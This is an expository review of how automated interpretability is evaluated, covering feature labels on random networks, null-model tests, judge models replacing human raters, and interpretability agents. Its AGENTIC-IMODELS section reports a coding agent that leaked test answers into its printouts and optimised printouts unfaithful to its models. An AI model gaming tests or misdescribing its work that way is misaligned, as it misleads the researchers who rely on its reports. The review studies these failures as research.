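Fuzzing agreed with people slightly better than the more compute-intensive simulation did, which gives some support for letting a model grade labels. But the human raters judged how well a label fitted the texts they were shown. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that a rater who sees only texts that activate a neuron can fail to notice that a label is much too broad, so people and judge models could agree because they make the same mistake. Labels that a person wrote for 100 features scored about the same as Llama's in fuzzing (0.75 against 0.76) and the same in detection, but higher in simulation (0.36 against 0.29).

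Paulo and colleagues also ran two controls. In fuzzing, labels assigned to the wrong features got a median score of 0.51, and labels for an autoencoder with random settings got 0.55, compared with 0.76 for real labels of real features. The scores are evidently not arbitrary, but the second control randomized only the autoencoder and still used a trained language model.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

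Heap, Lawson and colleagues reversed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026). They trained autoencoders in the normal way, but on the activations of transformers with random weights. These transformers were never trained, so an explanation of them can't describe anything they learned.

They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In a second version, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the model. A third version used the initial weights that Pythia's developers had saved before training. As a control, they fed the trained model noise by giving every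 token, such as "cat", a new random embedding each time it occurred.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and graded the labels, mainly by fuzzing. At every model size, trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise-fed control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed the same pattern. Heap and colleagues present the overall scores as curves, but for the largest model they also list individual scores for 16 random features from most of the versions. The table shows averages of those individual scores, as AUROCs, separately for the earlier layers (0 to 12) and the later ones (16 to 28).

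| Pythia-6.9B | All 16 features | Earlier layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Random, embeddings included | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Trained, fed with noise | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With only sixteen features, the small gaps could be due to chance. Still, in the later layers, where researchers expect the trained network's most abstract features, it scores lower than every other network except the one fed noise. Heap and colleagues also saw the trained model's curves get worse in those layers.

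The result held when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text and when they changed the number of features. In one check on the 1-billion-parameter model, they made the autoencoder so small that it reproduced the activations badly, but its labels still scored about as well as before.

Most of the random networks' labels are more or less correct. For example, one feature of a random network fires only on the word "vegetables". Llama labeled it accordingly, and the label scored 0.96. A person who checked the label against the text would approve it too. The network has never learned anything about vegetables, but it passes each token on in a consistent form, so it contains a direction that corresponds to the word. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has captured how the model works.

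Some of the labels look wrong, though. One random-network feature, which scored 0.946, has the label "Polite expressions of gratitude", but the five examples listed for it all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir".

### What did tell them apart

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks had only simple features, so they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. If *pₜ* is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy of the feature is

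H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Entropy is zero when a single token accounts for all of a feature's activation, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random networks. For the features in the table above, average entropy in the later layers was 0.52 for the trained model and 0.07 for both random versions, on the researchers' scale.

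Entropy alone does not measure quality, since the noise-fed control also had an average entropy of 0.52, and its features respond to all sorts of tokens without any pattern. The trained model differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and a high score. For example, one responded to many different numbers in street addresses, and its label, about numbers used as identifiers, scored 0.957. The word "number" appears in none of the examples, so something in the model must have grouped these tokens by their role.

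Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary. They claim only that the average label score can't show whether autoencoders have found what a trained model has learned, not that autoencoders fail to find it. They tested one family of fairly small models with one explainer, and the gap between trained and random networks might be wider in much larger models with more abstract features. They also didn't try intervention scoring, which might do better because a random network's output is meaningless to start with, and amplifying a feature is unlikely to turn it into text about reputation.

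They offer two hypotheses about why random networks yield readable features. One is that language has the structure autoencoders are designed to find, with many concepts but only a few that apply at once, and that random networks preserve this structure. An activation that is a sum of concept directions can be written as *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* lists their strengths, which are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are present at the same strengths, and an autoencoder can still find them.

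The other hypothesis is that random networks strengthen this structure or even create it. To test this, the researchers generated artificial data with 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, with about five concepts active at a time, and compared it with plain noise. Autoencoders could represent the concept data with far fewer active features than the noise. After both passed through a small random network, the difference almost disappeared, mainly because the noise became easier to represent. So a random network can make its input look more structured than it was. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in transformers. The control that received noise as input scored at chance level, which suggests that sparse structure alone doesn't produce good labels and that tokens also need a consistent form.

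### Dead salmon and null models

Other methods have also given plausible results on random networks. Meloux and colleagues cite earlier work showing that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, can look just as sensible after researchers randomise the model. They call such results dead salmon, after the dead fish whose brain scan seemed to show a response to photographs of people.

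The false alarms in the original salmon study are easy to correct. With a 5% false-alarm rate, testing 10,000 spots in a brain gives about 500 false alarms, and a standard correction for the number of tests removes nearly all of them. Meloux and colleagues ran a similar test on an untrained copy of BERT, a language model from 2018. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, they found parts of its activations that correlated with whether the review was favourable. The same correction would remove those correlations too. But it does not help with results like those of Heap and colleagues, where scores on random networks are far above chance and only a comparison with another network shows how little those scores mean.

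Their proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A poll of 1,000 voters gives an estimate of what the whole electorate thinks, with a margin of error, and an interpretability method likewise sees only a sample of what a network does. Before using one, researchers should settle which questions the explanation has to answer and how often each comes up (μ), what kinds of explanation they will allow (ℰ), and how they will measure a wrong answer (*D*). The error of an explanation *e* is then

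L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q), for questions q drawn from μ

Detection fits this description. The questions are whether the feature is active on particular excerpts, and it is active on half of them. The allowed explanations are short English phrases, and *D* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The detection score is 1 − *L*. This description makes it clear that the half-and-half mixture is a design choice and that the judge model, not the label, gives the answers. It also makes the standard error easy to calculate. For a score of 0.75 on 200 excerpts, it is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 0.03, so the label's true score could easily be 0.70 or 0.80.

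The comparison with random networks becomes a formal test. A null model is a version of the network that lacks whatever the explanation is supposed to describe. Researchers apply the same method to *B* null models, count how many score at least as high as the real network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real network outscores all 99 random networks, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If 30 of the random networks match or beat its score, p = 31/100 = 0.31. The real network is counted too, which adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction. If it were no different from the random networks, it would have a 1% chance of ranking first and a 31% chance of ranking in the top 31. With only 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

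Meloux and colleagues tried this on probes. Probes for favourable and unfavourable reviews easily beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the tokens and remains after passing through random layers. A third experiment tested probes for the geographic location of named places in Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers increased it slightly, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the final layers.

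The meaning of a low p-value therefore depends on the null model. Comparing the trained network with one that has random layers but trained embeddings tests the effect of training the layers, while comparing it with a fully random network tests the effect of training any part of the network, including the embeddings.

The choice of score matters at least as much. In Heap and colleagues' sample from the largest model, the random networks scored slightly above the trained one, so a test based on average fuzzing scores would probably give a high p-value, even though only the trained network can write English. A test that counted features with both high entropy and high scores might give a very low p-value. The procedure helps researchers avoid reading too much into a score, but it can't ensure that the score measures the right thing. Even a low p-value for the average wouldn't show whether any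 particular label was correct.

Computing time is a further difficulty for autoencoders. Meloux and colleagues point out that many null models take little computation, some only a single run of the network. But an autoencoder has to learn its features again from each random network. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one processor for each version of Pythia-6.9B, so 99 random versions would take more than nine months on one processor. For Pythia-160M, at about an hour each, they would take about four days.

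### When several explanations fit

Meloux and colleagues think that beating a random network is a weak test, and that the deeper problem is that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. A question is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest possible error.

Their example is a tiny network with an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher looking for the circuit might switch B off, see that the output never changes, and conclude that only A matters. Another might switch A off and conclude the same about B. Both explanations predict the output perfectly, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally small. But if the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered.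 Forcing B to 1 rules out the other explanation in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components.

In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish between the candidate explanations. Until someone finds those interventions, Meloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that fits, not just the one their method returned. For feature labels this list could be long, since many differently worded labels might score 0.9.

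Meloux and colleagues answer several objections. To the objection that the field needs better methods and not more statistics, they reply that many of the better methods so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers discovered one at a time. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm can keep that belief, but still needs evidence that singles the algorithm out. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between explanations, though the example of A and B shows that it does not always settle the choice. Others would treat explanations as only descriptive statistics of a network's behaviour. Meloux and colleagues accept this for claims about what a network does on given inputs, but a claim that a component carries out a step needs a causal test, because it is about what would happen under an intervention.

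The most practical objection is that an explanation is good if it helps with a real task, regardless of how it does on statistical tests. Meloux and colleagues also want explanations to be useful, but without a null model, a measure of usefulness can still favor meaningless explanations. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlighting is meaningless but helps users know when to trust a model.

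They also concede that researchers can choose the questions and the allowed explanations so that the explanation they favour wins, as long as they declare those choices. The framework doesn't apply to exploratory research, which is meant to produce hypotheses and, in their view, shouldn't have to pass a test at that stage. It also requires a system that researchers can describe as a causal model with a fixed range of inputs. It doesn't cover studies of whether people understand an explanation, so a label could beat all 99 random networks even if readers couldn't understand it.

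## Letting a model judge what is readable

An explanation that beats 99 random networks may still be impossible for people to follow. Researchers who study image networks can check this directly by showing people pictures and seeing whether they can work out what a part of the network responds to. Since 2024, a program has been able to take this test in place of people. In a May 2026 project, an AI agent wrote explanations meant for a language model to read.

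### The test with pictures

The test covers one unit at a time, either a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. A participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new images, one from each extreme, and picks the one that activates the unit more. If the nine strong images all contain dogs' snouts and one of the new images shows a poodle's face, the choice is easy. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

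Borowski and colleagues introduced this test in 2021. In a later version, people predicted how covering part of an image would change the activation. Both versions resemble Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation. The original test is fairly forgiving because the new images come from the extremes. A participant who thinks the unit responds to all animals will still choose the poodle over a car.

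Testing people is also slow. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses, at a cost of at least $12,000, but covered only 767 units from nine networks. It also found that two properties that can be measured without people, and that might make a unit easier to understand, did not predict how well people did. One was whether the unit's activation peaks clearly in one part of the image. The other was whether the unit activates sparsely, as a detector of one very particular pattern would.

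### Replacing the participant

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave the test to DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look. Its developers had adjusted it to match people's judgments of similarity. Write *E⁺* for the nine strong examples, *E⁻* for the nine weak ones, and *s(q, E)* for the average similarity between a new image *q* and the examples in *E*. The program first measures how much more *q* resembles the strong examples than the weak ones:

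Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then compares the new image that really is strong, *q⁺*, with the one that is weak, *q⁻*, and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] / 0.16))

Suppose the strong image has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the weak image has 0.35 and 0.40. The two values of Δ are 0.20 and −0.05, so their difference is 0.25 and p is about 0.83. The average of p over 20 pairs of new images is the unit's machine interpretability score. (The paper multiplies the difference by 0.16 instead of dividing by it, but p could then never exceed 0.66, and most of the published scores are far higher.) The researchers chose the constant 0.16 to fit human results on 5% of the units that people had already tested.

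The program does well whenever the images that activate the unit look alike, even though it doesn't identify what the unit detects. The researchers had to show that its performance predicts how well people do.

Across the nine networks, some of which people had tested in several settings, the average machine score had a correlation of 0.98 with the average human score. Two older similarity measures did just as well, at 0.98 and 0.99, even though their correlations for individual units were only 0.50 and 0.70. So a score can rank whole networks almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to individual units. DreamSim's correlation for individual units was 0.80. Each human score is based on only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that the resulting noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82.

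They also predicted in advance how well people would do on untested units. From two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation on the new data was 0.85. This is better support than judge models usually get. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also used studies with people to check its automated measures, including one that rates how clear the common theme is in a set of examples.

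### Seventy million units

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. They estimate that doing the same with human participants would cost over a billion dollars. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

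The same thing happened during the training of a single network. Before training, its units already scored above chance, and many responded mainly to colour. After one pass through the training images, the average score jumped to about 0.93, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one that uses blue to identify fish, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

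If so, the score partly measures how simple a unit is. Similarly, Heap and colleagues found good labels on random networks whose features mostly responded to single words. Choosing the version of the network with the highest score would have meant choosing one that had barely begun to learn.

Sparse autoencoders also had mixed results on this score. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, the original units averaged 0.91, and autoencoder features scored no higher. In a less readable layer of another network, the average rose from 0.85 for the original units to as much as 0.92 for the autoencoder features.

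Zimmermann and colleagues want a version of the score that developers could use in training, so that networks learn to be readable. They also warn that this might produce networks that score very well but remain obscure to people. Their tests with people can't show whether this would happen, because nobody had trained the tested networks to score well. DreamSim is a neural network, and training other networks to score well on it could produce units whose most strongly activating images are similar according to DreamSim but don't look alike to a person.

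### Statistical models written for a language model

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, put a readability score under exactly this kind of pressure. They argue that AI agents now do much of the work of data analysis, so its tools should suit an AI reader. Their target models are much simpler than language models. Each predicts a number from the columns of a table, such as a house's price from its size and age, and can print a description of itself. The printout is the explanation. For a linear regression it might include the formula

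y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

To measure readability, the researchers give GPT-4o the printout, without the model or the data, and ask it a question. For example, they might ask what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other columns are 0 (the answer is 5.97). A harder question gives the prediction and asks which x₀ would produce it. In the researchers' illustration, GPT-4o got a question of this kind wrong, although the formula contained all the information it needed. The 200 tests also include questions about which column matters most and where the prediction crosses a threshold. A program compares each answer with a known correct one, so the score doesn't depend on GPT-4o's opinion of the printout.

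A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, then tries to improve the models. It edits one file of code and measures the prediction errors on 65 datasets and the share of 43 readability tests that GPT-4o passes. It records the results and tries another idea, with instructions not to stop and ask a human whether to continue. Nine runs produced 467 models. The researchers held back the other 157 tests to check whether the printouts were readable in general or only suited the questions the agent had seen.

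To compare accuracy, the researchers ranked all the models on each dataset and scaled the average rank so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The most accurate conventional model, an opaque neural network called TabPFN, had a rank of 0.16, but GPT-4o passed only 17% of the held-out tests using its printout. GPT-4o passed 69% for ordinary linear regression, but the most readable conventional models were less accurate, with ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. HingeEBM, one of the models the agent invented, had a rank of 0.19 and a pass rate of 71%, so it improved on linear regression almost entirely in accuracy. Another of the agent's models reached a pass rate of 80%, with a rank of 0.36.

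The new models also seemed to help with complete analyses. Four agents answered research questions about 13 datasets, with and without the new models, and GPT-4o graded their work against analyses by human experts. Average grades rose by 73% for the weakest agent and 8% for the strongest. Using the same wording to point the agents to an existing package of readable models made little difference, so the prompt's emphasis on a particular package probably didn't cause the higher grades.

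### What the printouts leave out

The agent had instructions not to write the test answers into the text, but some of its models' printouts contained them anyway, most often in one of the Codex runs. These models scored much lower on the held-out tests, and the researchers confirmed the cheating by reading the printouts. A person could easily spot this form of cheating because the answers were written in plain words.

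A less obvious problem is that eight of the ten models the researchers examined closely use a printed form that the agent optimised separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for example, can print a single slope for a column while its predictions follow a line with bends in it. Suppose a column runs evenly from 0 to 10 and has no effect up to 5, after which each unit adds 2 to the prediction. The best-fitting straight line is

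y = x − 2.5

Someone reading the printout would then think that every unit adds 1, which isn't true anywhere. At x = 5 the line gives 2.5, but the model predicts 0.

Tests that require an exact prediction should penalise this. Tests of whether the column raises or lowers the prediction would not, because the slope has the right sign. Some tests also take the correct answer from the function that generated the data instead of the fitted model, so a printout could pass by describing the data well even if it misdescribes the model. A printout with a high pass rate can therefore be easy to read but still partly unfaithful to the model.

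The results also depend on which model does the reading. When GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o, they ranked the models much as GPT-4o had, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. But GPT-5.4 was stricter. HingeEBM's pass rate was only 50%, and TabPFN's fell to almost zero. When the printout lacked the information needed, GPT-5.4 often declined to answer, whereas GPT-4o had guessed and was sometimes right.

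### Would people do as well?

Singh and colleagues did not test any human readers. They describe their tests as a replacement for human experiments and acknowledge that language models grade both the readability tests and the final analyses. They say it is unclear how well the scores measure readability for people, and they leave that question to future user studies.

Some evidence suggests that the printouts suit people too. The questions come from earlier research on human readers, and the agent often kept printouts short by setting a limit, such as two levels in a decision tree. GPT-4o also has some of the same difficulties a person would. Across all the models, it could nearly always name the most important column, but it computed the right prediction only 24% of the time when twelve columns mattered. When the researchers used the stricter GPT-5.4 in the loop, the agent turned to linear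 models and compact trees, which are probably easier for people too.

That last result also supports the opposite worry, because it shows that the design depends on the reader. The overlap between what suits GPT-4o and what suits people may just reflect the limits of GPT-4o. A more capable reader could cope with a formula of 200 terms, which would give the agent less reason to keep printouts short. Singh and colleagues look forward to "potentially superhuman interpretation of complex data".

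*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence on the reader part of its definition of interpretability. A model is interpretable to a particular reader, who may be an expert, a group of people or another AI. For a reader with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, the paper sets three conditions. Each concept has to mean the same in the model as it does to the reader, the model's output has to depend only on those concepts, and the model has to combine them in ways the reader can work through. Only the second condition can be tested without knowing anything about the reader.

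A judge model may also differ from people in how it understands concepts or how much complexity it can handle. Barbiero and colleagues found that some models trained on images and text gave inconsistent answers about which of two pictures was redder. They also studied Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, and found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them, which they consider too many for a person to inspect. When they cut the number to 16, the predictions got worse. An AI reader might have no difficulty with 500, so the model could be interpretable to the AI but not to the person responsible for it.

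The way to find out is to ask people to make predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict a model's output correctly 70% of the time with an explanation and 60% without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 10 percentage points. The 60% baseline matters because people can often guess what a model will do. Singh and colleagues' pass rates have no such baseline, and GPT-4o's 17% on TabPFN suggests that some of the passes came from guessing.

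Their tests would be easy to turn into a study of this kind. Researchers could give people the same questions, show the printout to only half of them, and have a program mark the answers. The survey also recommends measuring whether different people interpret an explanation the same way. This would expose labels such as those containing "related to", which Huang and colleagues found too vague to test.

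### Explanations in the expert's own terms

A person might predict a model's outputs perfectly and still not notice that it is wrong about a patient. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026), a research agenda from Oxford, proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch such mistakes. The system it describes does not yet exist.

The main example is a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks for the reason. One language model, the investigator, reads the system's activations and answers questions about them. Another, the agent, chooses which tools to use, and the doctor gets an answer in medical terms that requires no knowledge of neurons. The answer might be that the system linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at this age. The doctor knows that this patient is an exception and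 says so, and the agent changes the system permanently.

Barez would test the explanations by giving experts predictions with known errors and counting how many errors they catch. Other experts would get no explanation, the model's own account of its reasoning, or a map highlighting parts of the input. The test would also count correct predictions that experts wrongly reject, because an explanation that made doctors suspicious of everything would lead them to catch every error. By this standard, an explanation fails if it persuades a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, however clear it is.

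This puts people back into the measurement, but they can check only part of what they are told. A doctor can judge whether iron deficiency is a sensible diagnosis, but has to trust the investigator on whether the system relied on it, because that depends on the activations. If the investigator made it up, the doctor's correction could be medically sound and still change the wrong thing. Barez argues that an explanation must have captured something real if it reveals an error the expert couldn't see before. Jacovi and Goldberg's example suggests otherwise, because in it meaningless highlighting helps users spot wrong answers.

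Another of the agenda's examples shows how much depends on the expert. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the AI system diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation is that the system gave too little weight to the flight, and the agenda treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't cause a cough or breathlessness. A doctor would more likely worry about a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal and is a known risk of long flights. A reader without medical training could easily accept the explanation and ask for a correction that made the system more dangerous.

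Checking a correction raises a similar difficulty. In one example, the doctor learns that hair colour influenced a recommendation about surgery and asks the agent to remove that influence. The agent adjusts the system until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters, then checks the change by asking the investigator the same question on test cases. But the adjustment was designed to produce that answer, and it might have made the influence undetectable to the investigator without removing it. Barez also plans to test explanations by changing what an explanation calls important and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. The doctor could do a simple version of this alone by editing the hair colour in a few dozen patient records and seeing whether the recommendations change.

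## An agent that explains circuits without a researcher

The agent in Barez's agenda is only a plan, but researchers have been building simpler ones since 2023. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses its own experiments on a target model, reads the results and decides what to try next. It can look for cases that would disprove its first idea, whereas GPT-4 and Llama labelled neurons and features from excerpts chosen for them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on circuits that people had already explained. The agent did fairly well, but most of the paper is about why that result is weaker evidence than it seems.

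### Practice on known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests explainers on more than 2,000 small functions built for the purpose, so the correct answers are known. The explainer can run a function on any input but can't see its code. One function returns the capital of any country outside South America and "undefined" for countries inside it. Another gives high values to words about road transport. GPT-4 tried "cat", "tree" and "car" on that one, and only "car" scored high. It then tested buses, boats and helicopters, and described the function as responding to ground transport. This was nearly right, but "train" had scored only 0.13, so the agent already had evidence that its description was too broad.

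GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It could miss a small region where a function behaved differently, such as the South American exception. The Llama-2 models often made up a function's outputs instead of running it.

The results also depended heavily on the scoring method. For functions that manipulate text, such as reversing a word, GPT-4 wrote code that reproduced the function exactly in 23% of cases. Its descriptions in words scored 82%, because a judge model only had to use them to pick the right example out of three.

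Experimenting didn't always help. On functions that respond to a concept, GPT-4 scored 56% when it chose all its own inputs, because it tended to start with everyday words like "apple", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. It scored 89% when it was given ten ready-made examples, whether or not it could also experiment. On functions that return facts, such as capitals, it did best with both examples and experiments, scoring 92%, compared with 74% with examples alone.

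*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that studies image networks. MAIA could find the images that activated a neuron most, generate new ones, and edit them, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt. For artificial neurons with known behaviour, human judges thought MAIA's description was closer to the truth than a human expert's in 53% of comparisons. But the researchers warned that MAIA still needed supervision, because it drew conclusions from small samples and favoured evidence for its existing hypothesis. The real neurons had no known correct description, so GPT-4 wrote the test cases from the competing descriptions. These tests would probably have missed any property that none of the descriptions mentioned.

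Experiments also cost money. *Beyond Top Activations* reran MAIA with a newer model at a cost of $65 to $116 per 100 neurons, whereas Choi and colleagues had spent less than $5 per 100 on labels without experiments. In the rerun, 10 to 20 of every 100 neurons got no description on the first attempt. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that can write its experiments more freely and build on the results of earlier ones.

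### From a circuit to a set of descriptions

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent circuits in language models to explain. Most of the components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens. The best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences that break off just before the indirect object. For example, a sentence might start with Mary and John going to a store and break off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The agent had to explain 18 of this circuit's heads, in six groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

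Finding the heads that belong to a circuit is a separate problem, which the researchers treated as solved. Their system starts with the list of components and 20 example sentences, and has to work out what each component does.

The agent is Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and it studies one component at a time. One of its tools shows which earlier tokens a head attends to. Another, the logit lens, shows which words a component's output makes more probable. A third, activation patching, swaps in the component's output from a different sentence, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2's neurons. The agent's instructions require patching because the other two tools can only show correlations. In each round, Claude analyses the latest results, writes several hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them. It stops when it judges that one of the hypotheses has held up.

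Head 9 in layer 9 is one of the name movers. In the first results, it attended mainly to the person who wasn't giving anything. Claude's hypotheses included that the head attends to the recipient of a gift, to whoever isn't acting, or to a fixed position early in the sentence. To test these, Claude changed the verb ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the other person and makes the model more likely to predict that name, which is close to the published account.

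Claude also went beyond its evidence in its conclusion. It wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment had tested. It also claimed that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a particular name, although the logit lens had shown the head's output pointing almost entirely to one name. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have no reason to doubt either claim.

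After describing every component, Claude receives another prompt to sort the descriptions into groups and summarise each group. It runs no further experiments at this stage.

### Scoring against published answers

The researchers took their answers from earlier papers on six tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name the recipient | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
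| Indirect object | Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Finish "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Add the "O" for "Chief Executive Officer" after "CE" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Recall the colour of one object among several | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Recall what is in a particular box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

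MLPs are blocks of neurons that process each token separately.

The first of three scores uses a judge model, GPT-5, which reads Claude's description of one component and picks the published group description that fits it best. The score is the share of components for which GPT-5 picks the right group.

For the second, GPT-5 does the same with Claude's description of a whole group. Suppose Claude forms a group of four, and three of them belong to the published group that GPT-5 picks. Claude also forms a group of two, and both belong to the published group that GPT-5 picks for them. The score is the average of these fractions, (3/4 + 2/2) / 2 = 0.875.

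The third score compares Claude's groups with the published ones without using the descriptions. It pairs the groups in whatever way gives the most overlap, then takes the fraction of components that are in the right group. If the published groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and Claude's are {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, only C is in the wrong group and the score is 5/6.

As a baseline, Claude received a standard set of results from the same tools for ten of the sentences and wrote each description in a single pass, without being able to request anything else.

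The researchers analysed the components three times and grouped each set of descriptions five times. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. Its scores were fairly high but usually short of a perfect match. Overall they were about the same as the baseline's, and the agent's extra experiments made no consistent difference to them.

High scores are also easier to get than they seem, because the judge is answering a multiple-choice question. In the greater-than task, the two published groups are all the MLPs and all the attention heads, so anyone who knew which kind of component was being described could choose correctly. A description with wrong details can still match if no other published description fits it better. Claude's odd remarks about the name mover probably wouldn't have lowered its score.

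### When the published answer is doubtful

Some of the disagreements made the researchers suspect errors in the answer key. In the Pythia task, Tigges and colleagues (2024) had described head 6 in layer 2 as a "previous-token" head, which copies information from the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this behavior. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text, and the previous token received the highest attention in only 42% of cases.

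This doesn't quite prove that the label is wrong. A head that chose at random among dozens of tokens would pick the previous one far less than 42% of the time. The label also came from sentences about Mary and John, where the head may behave more regularly than elsewhere. But a reader who saw "previous-token head" would expect much more than 42%, and an agent that described the head more cautiously could lose a point.

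More evidence came from the entity-tracking task, in which prompts list which object is in which box, then ask what one box contains. The published analysis, co-written by several of the same researchers, classified 40 of the 64 heads as "value fetchers", meaning that they find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. If so, each of these heads should attend most to the right object. Across 500 examples, 28 of the 40 did this less than half the time. One head did it 17% of the time, and in 66% of the examples the word it promoted most was an object from the wrong box.

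The label has some support, though. The paper's sample prompt has seven boxes, so a random choice among the objects would be right about 14% of the time. Most of the heads did better than that, and one was right in 90% of the examples. The researchers also replaced each head's output with its output from a different prompt. If a head had been making the right answer less probable, this should have made it more probable, but for every head it did so in fewer than a fifth of the examples. "Value fetcher" may describe the heads' combined effect well but many of the individual heads poorly.

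Published explanations also change as researchers learn more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how the networks computed these operations. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues (2025) found both incomplete and proposed a broader one. An agent that arrived at Wu's explanation in 2023 might have failed a test based on Chughtai's.

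### Experiments that earn no credit

A score based on the final description also does not measure how the agent reached it. The agent often tested whether its hypotheses held outside the original examples. To check whether one head responded specifically to people, it wrote a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client. Haklay and colleagues consider such testing an important advantage over the single-pass baseline, which could not do it, but it does not count toward any of the three scores.

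People can check the agent's work because it records each experiment and the reason for it, and they can rerun the experiment without trusting Claude. Checking 14 tool calls at five minutes each would take a little over an hour. Checking all 6,382 calls at the same rate would take about 530 hours, so people would again have to choose which explanations to check.

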